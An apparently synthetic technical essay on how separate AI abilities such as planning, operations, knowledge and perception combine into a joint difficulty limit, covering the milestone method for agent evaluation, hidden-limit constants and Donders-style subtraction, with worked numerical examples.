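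Psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, has long distinguished between compensatory and non-compensatory models. The suitable kind depends on the questions. *Development and validation of an ideological-political literacy scale for university students* uses a compensatory model for a survey of attitudes, because a student with strong patriotic feeling and a weak grasp of the law may still agree with a statement that touches on both.

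The best-known non-compensatory model, DINA, treats each skill as something a person either has or lacks. *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* writes the core of DINA as a product of ones and zeros, which equals 1 only if the person has every skill the question requires. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* explains that DINA also allows for slips and lucky guesses. DINA's counterpart, DINO, requires only one of the skills, and the same study compares this to insomnia, which either anxiety or depression can cause.

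Chart questions are mostly non-compensatory, since knowing more geography doesn't help a model read the height of a bar. But if the freight chart printed a total for all four countries, a model could work out one unreadable bar by subtracting the other three from the total. A model can also guess. On a question with four options, the model that should be right 72% of the time would be right about 79% of the time if it guessed at random whenever it failed.

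### One example in both directions

Suppose again that a model has normalised limits of 6 and 12 on two abilities, and that a problem at level d demands level d of both. The combination law gives a joint limit of 4, and the weakest-link rule gives 6. A compensatory rule with equal weights and a 50% threshold gives the average, 9.

To get a limit from the product rule, we must assume how accuracy falls with difficulty. Let the threshold be 90%, and suppose first that each extra level adds the same risk of failure. At difficulty d, success on the first part is then 0.9^(d/6), and success on the second is 0.9^(d/12). Their product is 0.9^(d/4), which reaches 90% at d = 4, the same limit the combination law gives. So the combination law follows from the product rule when the parts are independent and each has a steady failure rate.

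If the risk instead grows with each level, the joint limit is higher. It is about 5.4 for success rates of 0.9^((d/6)²) and 0.9^((d/12)²). The more sharply accuracy drops near a limit, the closer the product rule's joint limit is to the lowest individual limit.

Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest a sharper drop in accuracy than the law requires. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 90% and 10% limits for multiplication, about 220,000 and 2 million, are 9 times apart, whereas a steady failure rate would put them 22 times apart. Setting b to about 135,000 would restore the 22-fold ratio, so the choice of constants can make up for a mismatch of this size.

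Now let the joint limit be 4 and one part be 6, and solve for the hidden part.

| Rule | Joint limit from 6 and 12 | Hidden part if the joint limit is 4 and the known part is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Combination law, or product with a steady failure rate | 4 | 12 |
| Product with a growing failure rate | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Weakest link | 6 | 4 |
| Compensatory, equal weights | 9 | 2 |

The two values of 5.4 are a coincidence. If the known part is reasoning and the hidden part is perception, the combination law implies that perception is twice as strong as reasoning, so a developer should work on reasoning. Under the weakest-link rule, the same scores imply that perception is holding the model back.

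The rules also differ in what we can infer from the data. If the joint limit and the known limit are both 6, the hidden limit must be infinite under the combination law, but it can be any value of 6 or more under the weakest-link rule.

### A test of the product rule on agents

Researchers have tested the product rule more directly on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. If a task has four stages and an agent passes each 20% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.16% of the time, and 100 attempts will most likely produce no success at all. Phuong and colleagues' 2024 milestone method starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones. With 100 attempts at each stage, the evaluator would see about 20 successes per stage and could multiply the four success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task.

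Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that the agents could complete often enough to count successes directly. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and involved running code and solving logic and mathematics questions. The agents used GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5-Turbo for easier tasks. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish. They also ran each milestone 100 times, starting from earlier runs that had passed the previous milestone.

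Højmark and colleagues first counted a complete run as a success only if it passed every milestone in the right order. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one of the ten tasks, which would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. When they instead counted any run that ended with the correct answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

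The multiplication was sound, but the estimates were too low because agents found routes to the answer that skipped the milestones or took them in another order. This happened even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks. They expect the bias to be larger in realistic work such as debugging a big program, where the steps can be done in many valid orders. The agents are now more than two years old, but newer ones are unlikely to find fewer routes.

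Estimating a hidden ability with the product rule can produce the opposite error. If the model answers some questions without needing the image, dividing its overall success rate by its success rate for reasoning gives too high a figure for perception.

### Work since 2024

More recent research has examined the other assumption, that the parts behave the same in combination as they do alone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) revisited a task from Phuong and colleagues' evaluation on which two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If a model had instead failed the whole task 40 times, we could say with 97.5% confidence only that its success rate was below 8.8%. With the same 40 failures spread over four milestones, their figures imply an upper bound of about 1 in 16,600 for passing all four in a row. Nearly all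 of the difference between these bounds comes from multiplying the limits for the four milestones together.

Multiplying the success rates of separate milestones can underestimate how often an agent completes them all if the successes share a cause. Suppose an agent finds an approach that works for every milestone on 10% of runs, and fails every milestone on the rest. Tested separately, each milestone has a success rate of 10%. The product for two milestones is 1%, but the agent completes both 10% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' bound therefore assumes that nothing in an agent's history raises its chance of passing a milestone above the rate in the test, and they note that the milestone test doesn't check this.

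The risk that the agent completes the task also depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record of 40 failures is enough to show that the risk is below 1% for at least 169 attempts at individual milestones, compared with only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the product rule to the length of a task. If a task is a chain of equal subtasks, each with the same chance of failure, doubling its length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks should complete 25% of two-hour tasks. Ord compared this with data from METR, a research organisation that measures task length by how long a human needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 50% of 59-minute tasks, so it should have completed 80% of 19-minute tasks. METR's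 estimate of the task length for 80% success was 15 minutes, within the margin of error.

Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on (reported in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). But Zhao shows that the data can't establish this either. If tasks differ in difficulty and each has its own constant failure rate, the average over all of them looks the same as a rate that declines within each task, because the longest tasks that agents complete tend to be easy for their length.

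Zhao then tested directly whether the early steps of a task are as easy when the task is longer. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result, and the 24-step version was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) on the short version, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) on the long one. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, was tested on 48 and 96 steps, and its accuracy on the first 48 fell by 31.5 percentage points in the longer version. In a follow-up with Qwen, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more steps added little.

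Unrelated tasks interfere with each other too. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) selected questions that a model had solved on their own in three out of three attempts, then put 3 to 20 of them in one prompt. Accuracy fell on every dataset, including graduate-level science questions, except two that need little reasoning. The comparison scores came from fresh runs, so selecting questions on which the model had been lucky shouldn't explain the decline. The proposed explanation is that models misallocate an implicit budget for thinking. This is close to the shared budget that would make the combination law true, but the experiment didn't test whether reciprocals add.

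Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better methods from the study of rare events, and some researchers have begun to do so. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts multilevel splitting to a model's internal activations. Multilevel splitting also multiplies together the chances of passing successive stages. The adapted method less often gives an estimate of zero for events that do happen, and its estimates are often better than those of other methods. Such methods help estimate rare events, but an evaluator can't use them to work out how two different abilities combine.

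Estimates of a hidden ability come out too low when abilities interfere with each other, and too high when the model can answer without the hidden one. Suppose a model perceives correctly 90% of the time and reasons correctly 80% of the time when each is tested alone. Without interference, it would score 72% (90% of 80%) on questions that need both. If doing both together lowers the score to 60%, dividing 60 by 80 gives 75% for perception, which is 15 points too low. If the model instead answers some questions without relying on the image and scores 76%, the same division gives 95%, which is 5 points too high.

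## Replacing an unmeasured limit with a constant

To apply the combination law to questions about images, an evaluator needs a value for every limit, including any that nobody can measure. Chen and colleagues fill the gap in *RBF++* with their constant assumption, which gives an unmeasured limit one fixed value throughout a scenario, meaning a given set of tasks, inputs and prompts. With normalised limits, the law becomes

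1/B ≈ 1/B₁ + … + 1/Bⱼ + z

B₁ to Bⱼ are the limits that evaluators can measure, and z is the constant. If the hidden limit is H on the same scale, then z = 1/H, so a larger z means a weaker hidden ability. When several limits are hidden, each has its own constant, but only the sum of these constants affects the joint limit B.

### The hidden limit as a ceiling

Suppose a model has a normalised limit of 10 for planning and 15 for operations (the work within each step). Since 1/10 + 1/15 = 1/6, their combined limit is 6. If the hidden limit is 12, then z = 1/12 and the joint limit is 4, since 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. The table shows what happens when one side changes.

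| Case | Planning and operations combined | Hidden limit | Joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Planning and operations twice as good | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Planning and operations ten times as good | 60 | 12 | 10 |
| Planning and operations perfect | unlimited | 12 | 12 |
| Poorer images | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The joint limit can't exceed 12, no matter how good the other abilities become. A developer who knew the hidden limit could therefore tell when further work on planning would help little.

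The last row shows how the assumption can fail. Poorer images cut the hidden limit to 3 and the joint limit to 2, but an evaluator who keeps the old constant still predicts 4. The evaluator can't detect this error from the measured limits, because planning and operations are unchanged.

A mixture of images causes a similar problem within a single test. If half the images are clear (H = 12) and half are poor (H = 3), averaging the two reciprocals gives a joint limit of about 2.7. The model can manage level 4 on the clear images but only level 2 on the poor ones, so the joint limit is wrong for both. Real tests may well be this uneven, since GPT-6 Astra did much worse at counting objects than on Su and colleagues' visual questions as a whole.

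Chen and colleagues use the letter z inconsistently, which makes their formulas easy to misread. In their general formula, z is a reciprocal, as it is here. For images, they write that direct answers measure the hidden limit "as z₁", but they then add z₁ to a sum of reciprocals, so it must be a reciprocal too. A few lines later, z is the limit of perception itself and z′ = 1/z is its reciprocal. Confusing the two in the example, by adding 12 instead of 1/12, would give a joint limit of about 0.08 instead of 4.

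### Fitting the constant

An evaluator can fit z on a development set, as Chen and colleagues did for the law's other constants, N and b. The evaluator chooses the value that brings the formula closest to the observed joint limit. In the example, z = 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12.

With only one joint limit to match, the evaluator can almost always find a z that fits. Any joint limit below 6 gives a positive z, so the formula fits perfectly whether or not it is true. If the evaluator also has to find N and b for both planning and operations, they have five numbers to fit.

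A fitted z may also include the constant term that Chen and colleagues dropped when they derived the law. That term has the same position in the formula as z, so if it isn't zero on a new task, the fitted z will include it in the hidden ability's share.

### Using direct answers

The other way to find z is direct-answer prompting, in which the model answers without writing out any reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue that such an answer doesn't depend on planning or step-by-step operations. Only the hidden limit then restricts the model's performance, so measuring that performance reveals the limit.

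Chen and colleagues first proposed this in 2024 for MGSM, a set of mathematical word problems in several languages. Solving one requires planning, calculating and understanding the language. They used the model's direct-answer accuracy as the language limit, taking the scores from *Cross-lingual Prompting* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 averaged 48.6% over ten languages, ranging from 7.6% in Telugu to 62.0% in French and Russian. Chen and colleagues report that the three limits together matched the combination law.

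But GPT-3.5's 56.0% accuracy in German is not a limit, because a limit is a level of difficulty and accuracy depends on the mix of problems. The law also uses two limits, one for the 90% threshold and a higher one for the 10% threshold, while the accuracy is a single figure. The constants N and b can stretch or shift that figure, but they can't place it on a scale of difficulty.

Accuracy in each language could perhaps serve as a rough measure of how hard that language is for the model, but the argument would then be nearly circular, because it would use success on MGSM problems to explain success on the same problems.

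To convert an accuracy into a limit, an evaluator must know how hard the questions were and how accuracy falls with difficulty. Suppose a model answering directly gets 81% of questions right, all of them at level 6. If each extra level adds the same risk of failure, accuracy at level d is 0.9^(d/H), where H is the hidden limit, the level at which accuracy is 90%. Since 0.81 is 0.9², H is 3. If the added risk instead grows with each level, as in 0.9^((d/H)²), the same 81% gives an H of about 4.2. Both calculations also assume that the questions can be placed at level 6 for the hidden ability, and evaluators lack such a difficulty scale for perception.

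The "direct" scores are also hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues use "direct" to mean that they gave the model the problem as it stood, not that they told it to leave out its working. Chat models often work through a problem without being asked, and the scores suggest that GPT-3.5 did so. Asking for a chain of thought in the problem's own language raised its average only from 48.6% to 51.0%. The same request raised GPT-3 from 11.3% to 23.7% and PaLM from 18.3% to 48.7%, in results that Qin and colleagues reproduce for these two older models. If GPT-3.5 was already writing out its steps, its "direct" scores depend on planning and calculation as well as on language.

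### The test on M3CoT

The evidence for treating the limit as constant with images comes from M3CoT, a benchmark of 11,459 multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and commonsense. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) removed questions that people could answer without the image and kept only those that require at least two steps of reasoning based on it.

For *RBF++*, Chen and colleagues used the natural-science questions, which cover subjects such as magnets, ecosystems and chemical concentrations. They tested only GPT-4o, with no worked examples in the prompt. The hidden limit was what they call the "vertical domain" limit, which covers both knowledge of the subject and perception of the image. They estimated it from direct answers and combined it with limits for planning and operations. They then plotted boundaries for 90% and 10% accuracy and report that both "clearly emerge" and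 satisfy the formula.

Chen and colleagues don't give a value for z, N or b in the main text or the appendix. They don't say whether they held any questions out of the fitting, although M3CoT comes with a development set of 1,127 questions across all its subjects. They also report no error figure and no comparison with a formula that omits z. The test shows at most that, with some constant, the formula can follow the boundaries of one model on one topic.

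A more demanding test would fix z and then change something else. In the example, a tool that did the operations perfectly would leave only the planning limit of 10 and the hidden limit of 12, so the joint limit should rise from 4 to about 5.5. If it rose to 8 instead, the constant or the law would be wrong. A simpler check would be to estimate z once from direct answers and again by fitting, and see whether the two estimates agree.

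In related results on M3CoT, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o did at least 26.7% better on questions inside the 90% boundary than on others, which is unsurprising if they drew the boundary from the same scores. They also had the model generate its own examples, which is closer to testing a prediction on new material. More than 56% of these fell inside the 90% boundary, and accuracy on those was 85.3%. The boundary therefore picked out examples that the model handled well, though its accuracy was almost five points below the 90% that defines the region.

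The 10% boundary is harder to interpret, because the questions are multiple choice. Random guessing scores 30.62% on M3CoT's natural-science questions, so a model that saw nothing and guessed would never fall to 10%, however hard the questions became. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report about 10% accuracy beyond this boundary, and voting over several answers did not raise it. There are three possible explanations for a score that far below chance, and none of them identifies a limit of perception: the model favours particular wrong options, it fails to give a usable answer, or the region collects questions that it happened to get wrong.

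Thresholds of about 38% and 93% would suit this test better than 10% and 90% because they account for guessing. A model that knows the answer 10% of the time and guesses otherwise should score about 38%, and one that knows it 90% of the time should score about 93%.

### Steps the model doesn't write down

The assumption that direct answers involve no reasoning is also hard to justify on M3CoT, where written solutions average 10.9 steps. GPT-4V, an older model, got 54.66% of the natural-science questions right when answering directly, well above chance. It must have done some of the reasoning internally or found shortcuts, such as ruling out implausible options, so its score depends on more than knowledge and perception.

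Any unwritten reasoning makes the hidden ability look weaker than it is. Suppose again that the true hidden limit is 12, and that the model can plan and carry out operations up to a combined limit of 6 without writing anything down. Its limit for direct answers is then 4. An evaluator who takes this 4 as the hidden limit and combines it with the limit of 6 counts planning and operations twice, and so predicts a joint limit of 2.4 instead of the true 4.

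A deeper conflict with the evidence is that chain of thought can improve scores. When Chen and colleagues introduced M3CoT, they found that chain of thought raised GPT-4V's natural-science score from 54.66% to 63.09% and that of Google's Gemini from 41.25% to 49.68%. Chain of thought could never help if a direct answer depended on the hidden limit alone. The model in the example would then answer directly up to level 12 but fail above level 4 when it wrote out a chain of thought, because planning and operations would also limit it.

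Direct answers plausibly do worse because the model has had no chance to plan. If so, the direct score doesn't isolate the hidden limit. The premise is much safer for questions that need only a glance at the image. Finding the tallest bar, for example, takes almost no planning, with or without written reasoning.

Reasoning models weaken the premise further, because they normally work through a problem before answering, whatever the prompt requests. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 81.40% with a direct prompt on M3CoT's questions about social science and social commonsense, compared with 57.23% for GPT-4o. Some of that difference may come from o1's better perception or knowledge, but its hidden reasoning is an obvious alternative explanation. An evaluator would have to switch off the reasoning in such models, and many developers don't let users do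 so fully.

### Moving the constant from one prompt to another

Even if direct answers isolated the hidden limit perfectly, the evaluator would still have to apply the result to chain-of-thought prompts. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their constants stay fixed "for a given task and prompt strategy", which does not cover measuring z with one prompt strategy and using it with another.

*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of prompt on 293 perception questions, which mainly test visual recognition and need very little reasoning. Most models did worse when asked to reason step by step. The largest drop was 6.8 points, or about 20 questions, for the small open-weight model InternVL2.5-8B.

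Part of this result may come from how the researchers sorted the questions. Before experts reviewed each question, Jiang and colleagues provisionally sorted the categories using the scores of GPT-4o and another model. They treated a category as reasoning if chain of thought helped and as possible perception if it didn't. Questions chosen partly because chain of thought didn't help will tend to show no benefit from it. The expert review reduces this concern, and InternVL2.5-8B was not one of the two models used for sorting.

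The drop is also compatible with a constant hidden limit. Writing out steps could add to the model's planning while its perception stays the same, and the combination law predicts a lower score in that case. Or the model may perceive the image less accurately when it has to describe it in words. The overall scores can't distinguish these explanations, so an evaluator would have to check what the model reports seeing under each prompt, using images whose contents are known exactly.

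Scores on M3CoT depend a lot on the style of written reasoning. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4V to describe the image before reasoning, it scored 54.66% on natural science, the same as with direct answers and 8.4 points lower than with ordinary chain of thought. On the social questions, *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* found that ordinary chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 1.89 points but lowered o1's by 15.15. If z is held at the value measured with direct prompts, changes in planning and operations must account for all these differences. Neither experiment measured those limits separately, so this can't be ruled out, but it leaves the constant with little support.

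### Plans that change what the model has to see

The combination law also assumes that the parts are independent. For images, this means that a new way of planning should not change the limits of operations or perception.

Chen and colleagues report an exception in *RBF++*. Writing the reasoning as a computer program helped with planning on text problems, but on M3CoT it raised errors within individual steps by 7% and lowered accuracy below that of ordinary chain of thought. They suggest that code suits sequential logic but not the spatial and visual work that images require.

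Their advice on prompting also relies on an interaction. Their earlier prompt, which asked for few steps and small calculations, lowered GPT-4o's natural-science score from 74.07% to 68.84%. The score rose to 78.93% with a longer version, MARP++, which tells the model to split perception into several steps whenever it is very difficult.

Splitting perception into steps may have made it easier, in which case the limit of perception depends on the plan. Otherwise, the gain must have come from better planning or operations, although Chen and colleagues designed the new instructions specifically to address perception and knowledge. The result doesn't settle which explanation is right because the prompt also changes several other things, including the permitted number of steps.

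The definition of a scenario allows an evaluator to treat each new prompt as a new scenario with its own constant, which would preserve the assumption. But the constant would then not help the evaluator choose between prompts, because they would have to test each prompt before knowing its z.

### Constants set by experts

AI risk models have a similar gap when a chain of events includes a step that nobody can measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 paper from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, breaks cyberattacks into steps and uses experts' estimates of how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would change quantities such as the chance of success. The researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's, and supplemented it with language models that played the part of experts.

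The researchers express the uncertainty in each answer as a spread of possible values instead of one fixed number. They carry it through to the final risk with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from each spread. Evaluators of perception could do the same with z. If the hidden limit in the example could be anywhere from 8 to 16, the joint limit would be between about 3.4 and 4.4. This range represents the uncertainty better than a single value of 4, but it is only as good as the judgement that the hidden limit lies between 8 and 16.

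### Everything else that ends up in the constant

To answer the charge that they have left something out, Chen and colleagues argue that any limit the evaluator neglects only changes the value of the constant and has no significant effect on the overall analysis. In 2024 they made the same argument about a constant k, which they said also reflects how independent the limits are. k should be close to zero when the limits are well defined and independent.

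The defence is sound for prediction within a fixed scenario, as long as the combination law holds. Suppose the hidden limit of 12 combines a perception limit of 20 with a domain knowledge limit of 30 (1/20 + 1/30 = 1/12). An evaluator who never considered domain knowledge will still get the right joint limit. The prediction will also remain right if planning improves, provided perception and domain knowledge don't change.

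Reading the constant as a measure of perception is a mistake, because the constant also includes domain knowledge, any interaction between the parts and any error in the law itself. In the example, the constant is 12, but the true limit of perception is 20. If the developer then trains the model on enough science that knowledge no longer limits it, the hidden limit rises from 12 to 20. The evaluator would conclude that perception has improved by two-thirds, although it has not changed.

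## Splitting an ability and inferring the unmeasured part

A single constant for everything hidden can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or misreads the image. Chen and colleagues' second method in *RBF++*, which they call division, tries to separate the two. It splits the hidden limit H into a limit K for domain knowledge and a limit P for perception:

1/H = 1/K + 1/P

The evaluator measures K and treats only perception as a constant, z′ = 1/P. If B₁ and B₂ are the limits for planning and operations, the joint limit B follows from

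1/B ≈ 1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + 1/K + z′

In the earlier example, planning had a limit of 10, operations 15, knowledge 30 and perception 20. The four reciprocals add up to 1/4, so the joint limit is 4.

Knowledge can now vary from subject to subject without changing the constant. Evaluators can also test knowledge without an image, for example by asking in text which of the four countries in the freight chart are landlocked. Chen and colleagues restrict the method to datasets with stable demands on perception.

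They tested the division in much the same way as the single constant, apparently using GPT-4o on M3CoT again. They again report that the 90% and 10% boundaries agree with the formula but give no measure of the fit. They also do not say whether the longer formula fits better than the one with a single hidden term, the comparison that would support a split.

When they describe this test, they also don't explain how they measured the difficulty of the knowledge a question needs. In 2024 Chen and colleagues had counted the named entities in each hop of a HotpotQA question. That measure would work poorly for M3CoT. A program that recognises names finds two in a question about Austria and Hungary and none in a question about which pair of magnets attracts more strongly, though the second may need more knowledge. The count also describes only the question. To get a knowledge limit from it, an evaluator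 would still have to find the model's accuracy at each count on questions that need only knowledge.

### Any split fits

Suppose the hidden limit is 12 and nobody has measured knowledge separately. Each of these pairs satisfies the formula exactly:

| Knowledge limit | Perception limit |
|---|---|
| 13 | 156 |
| 15 | 60 |
| 24 | 24 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 60 | 15 |

For every knowledge limit above 12, there is a perception limit that satisfies the equation. The equation would also hold if we gave the two parts different names. The split becomes informative only when someone measures one of the parts with other data.

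In the 2024 version, even that wasn't enough. Chen and colleagues then wrote the split with a leftover constant, like the k in their main formula:

1/H = 1/K + 1/P + k₂

If H is 12 and K is 30, perception is 20 when k₂ is zero and 33 when k₂ is 0.02. Each further split adds another leftover term to Chen and colleagues' formulas, although they wrote that further splits add no complexity. The 2025 version drops k₂, so anything k₂ would have accounted for now counts as perception.

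### The residual estimate

To see how well the subtraction works, take questions that need almost no planning or calculation, so that only knowledge and perception limit the model. The residual estimate of perception is then

1/P = 1/B − 1/K, or P = BK / (K − B)

Suppose the joint limit is 4. Small changes in the measured knowledge limit have these effects:

| Measured knowledge limit | Residual estimate of perception |
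|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
| 4.5 | 36 |
| 4.2 | 84 |
| 4 | infinite |
| 3.9 | −156 |

If the true knowledge limit is 5 but the evaluator measures it as 4.5, a 10% error, the perception estimate is 80% too high. A 10% error in the other direction makes the estimate 27% too low, at 14.7.

The difference between 1/4 and 1/5 is small compared with either of them, so an error that is small relative to 1/5 can be large relative to the difference. For small errors, the percentage error in perception (P) is about P/K times the percentage error in knowledge (K). The multiplier is 4 when K is 5 and P is 20, but 20 when K is 4.2 and P is 84. Errors in the joint limit (B) are magnified slightly more, because their multiplier is P/B.

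The same arithmetic gives a more stable estimate when perception is the weaker part. With a joint limit of 4 and a knowledge limit of 20, perception is 5, and a 10% error in knowledge only moves the estimate to between 4.9 and 5.1. A residual estimate can therefore show fairly reliably that perception is weak, but when perception is strong, it is a poor guide to how strong.

Scales with only whole levels add further error. A model that passes level 5 and fails level 6 might have a knowledge limit anywhere from 5 up to 6. Even if the joint limit is exactly 4, the perception limit could be anywhere between 12 and 20. If the joint limit is known only to lie between 4 and 5, the perception limit is at least 12 and has no upper bound.

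A limit cannot be negative, so a result like −156 must be wrong. The cause may be sampling error, a knowledge test that required harder knowledge than the image questions did, or the model finding answers by elimination. Throwing out negative results and averaging the rest would make perception look worse than it is, because it removes only the errors in one direction. It is better to average the values of 1/P first, including negative ones, and report a range.

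Real questions also involve planning and operations. In the example at the start of this section, planning, operations and knowledge have a combined limit of 5, so the evaluator still subtracts 1/5 from 1/4. But the combined limit now depends on three measurements, each with its own error.

### Donders and pure insertion

Psychologists have used this kind of subtraction since the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to time mental processes. The Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* quotes his plan to "interpose into the process of physiological time some new components of mental action". The extra time would show how long the new component took.

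Donders used three tasks. In the first, a person pressed a button when a light came on. In the second, there were two lights and one button, and the person pressed the button only for the target light. In the third, each light had its own button. Donders reasoned that the second task adds discrimination to the first and that the third adds a choice of response. If the tasks took 220, 260 and 310 milliseconds (invented figures), discrimination would take 40 milliseconds and choice 50.

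*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) sets out what the method assumes. The evaluator must know which processes each task involves, and the durations of those processes must add. The processes shared by two tasks must also take the same time in both, an assumption called "pure insertion". This assumption could easily fail here, because a person can have a finger ready to press when there is a single light but must hold back when there are two. If holding back slows the press by 15 milliseconds, the subtraction gives 40 milliseconds for discrimination when the true time is 25.

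For a vision-language model, pure insertion would mean that replacing a text description with an image leaves knowledge, planning and operations unchanged. This may not hold, because Zhao found that longer lists of numbers in the prompt made a model less accurate at the same early steps, and the hundreds of tokens that an image adds could have a similar effect. If so, the subtraction would make the model's perception look worse than it is.

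Sternberg describes a test of pure insertion that uses four tasks, so that each of two processes appears with and without the other. For the freight question, the evaluator could give the figures as text or as a chart, and could either name Austria and Hungary or ask for "the landlocked countries". If the combination law and pure insertion both hold, the limits from the running example would be:

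| Version of the question | Added demand | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text, countries named | none | 6 |
| Text, "landlocked" | knowledge | 5 |
| Chart, countries named | perception | 4.6 |
| Chart, "landlocked" | both | 4 |

Adding the knowledge demand should raise the reciprocal of the limit by the same amount in both formats. Here it does, since 1/5 − 1/6 and 1/4 − 1/4.6 are both about 0.033. If the last limit were 3.5 instead of 4, the increase with a chart would be about 0.07, twice the increase with text. Either pure insertion or the combination law would then be wrong, but this test wouldn't show which.

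Leaving out one of the middle tasks makes the test impossible to fail. Sternberg gives an example from brain imaging, where two researchers proposed checking that the total increase in activity across three tasks of growing complexity equals the sum of the two separate increases. The two are always equal because this is an algebraic identity. The division formula has the same weakness if the evaluator calculates perception by subtracting knowledge from the hidden limit, because adding the two parts back together must give the hidden limit, whatever the model does.

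A better check is to change one part and see whether the estimate of the other stays the same. Suppose the joint limit is 4, knowledge is 5 and perception is 20. The evaluator then uses more obscure facts with the same images, and the measured knowledge limit falls to 4. The joint limit should fall to about 3.3. If it falls to 3 instead, the residual estimate of perception drops from 20 to 12 even though the images haven't changed, which means something other than perception is affecting the estimate.

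### Two tasks that combine the parts differently

Evaluators can sometimes separate two processes without measuring either one alone. Sternberg describes a method Larry Jacoby devised in 1991 to separate conscious from unconscious memory. People studied a list of words and then completed word beginnings. They could use any word in one task but had to avoid words from the list in the other. Conscious memory helped them produce listed words in the first task and avoid them in the second.

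The same design could separate a model's perception from its expectations. A tester could show the model pictures of bananas, some yellow and some digitally coloured blue, and ask for the colour. Suppose the model answers "yellow" for 95% of the yellow bananas and 15% of the blue ones. If it relies on its expectation only when perception fails, the difference of 80 percentage points is the rate at which perception succeeds. Perception fails on the other 20%, and the model answers "yellow" from expectation in three-quarters of those cases, which gives the 15%.

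This calculation is valid only if perception works equally well for both colours. Failures of perception must also be unrelated to the strength of the expectation. Sternberg calls the corresponding assumption about memory controversial. The 80% figure is an accuracy on one set of pictures, so the evaluator would have to repeat the experiment at several levels of difficulty to find a limit.

### Sternberg's additive factors

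Sternberg's reply to Donders, *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), avoids pure insertion. The experimenter makes some stages harder instead of adding or removing any. Suppose that dimming the lights slows people by 30 milliseconds, and crossing their hands, so that the left hand answers the right-hand light, slows them by 50. If the two changes affect different stages, and the stages run one after another, both changes together should slow people by 80 milliseconds. If they slow people by 120, the two changes probably affect a stage in common, or the stages don't run one after another.

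This is a big advantage for studying perception, because it is hard to find a task that doesn't involve it. Sternberg gives the example of research on lack of sleep. Experiments that varied several factors within one task suggested that lack of sleep impairs the identification of what people see but not the selection of a response. Researchers who compared many tasks concluded that it impairs all thinking. Both findings make sense if every task involves some perception.

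With a vision-language model, the evaluator could vary the contrast of a chart and the obscurity of the countries in it. If the product rule holds, the two effects should multiply rather than add, because the model is scored on accuracy instead of duration. Suppose the model scores 90% on clear charts of familiar countries, 72% when the chart is faint and 81% when the countries are obscure. Faintness multiplies accuracy by 0.8 and obscurity by 0.9, so the model should score 64.8% on faint charts of obscure countries. If the percentage-point losses added instead, it would score 63%.

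Telling these two predictions apart would take about 8,300 independent questions in each of the four conditions if the difference must be twice its standard error. Larger effects would require far fewer questions. If each change halved accuracy, the model would score 22.5% with both changes under the product rule and zero if the losses added.

Each change must also affect only the part it is meant to affect. That may not be true of charts, because knowledge can help a model read. A model that knows the countries of Europe can fill in a label that is too faint to read in full, but it may not be able to do so for the districts of a country it doesn't know. Faintness would then impair reading more when the places are obscure. A very faint chart could also make the model guess from what it knows about the countries instead of reading the bars. Sternberg warns against this kind of change, because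 a change should alter how well a process works without adding, removing or replacing processes.

However, an interaction doesn't prove that knowledge and perception are inseparable. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) extended the method to tasks in which some processes run at the same time. In these tasks, factors that slow separate processes generally interact. For example, if two people work side by side and the job ends when both have finished, slowing the faster one makes no difference until that person becomes the slower one.

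The method can show that contrast and obscurity affect different parts of the process, and how much harm each change does. But even a perfect result wouldn't give a value for P, because the method doesn't measure how much perception limits the model on the original, clear chart.

### What MARP++ shows about the split

Chen and colleagues' practical evidence comes from MARP++, the longer prompt they wrote to address perception and knowledge. GPT-4o's total score on M3CoT was 68.68% with ordinary chain of thought, 67.82% with their earlier prompt, MARP, and 73.77% with MARP++.

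Besides telling the model to split difficult perception into steps, MARP++ tells it to use all the available information, apply only the domain knowledge the current step requires, and plan fewer than 15 steps. It also drops MARP's cap on the size of multiplications. Any of these changes could have raised the score.

The combination law itself allows several explanations. In the running example, suppose a new prompt raises the joint limit from 4 to 4.4. If only one part changed, the gain could come from any of these improvements:

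| Part | Old limit | New limit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10 | 12.9 |
| Operations | 15 | 22.8 |
| Perception | 20 | 36.7 |
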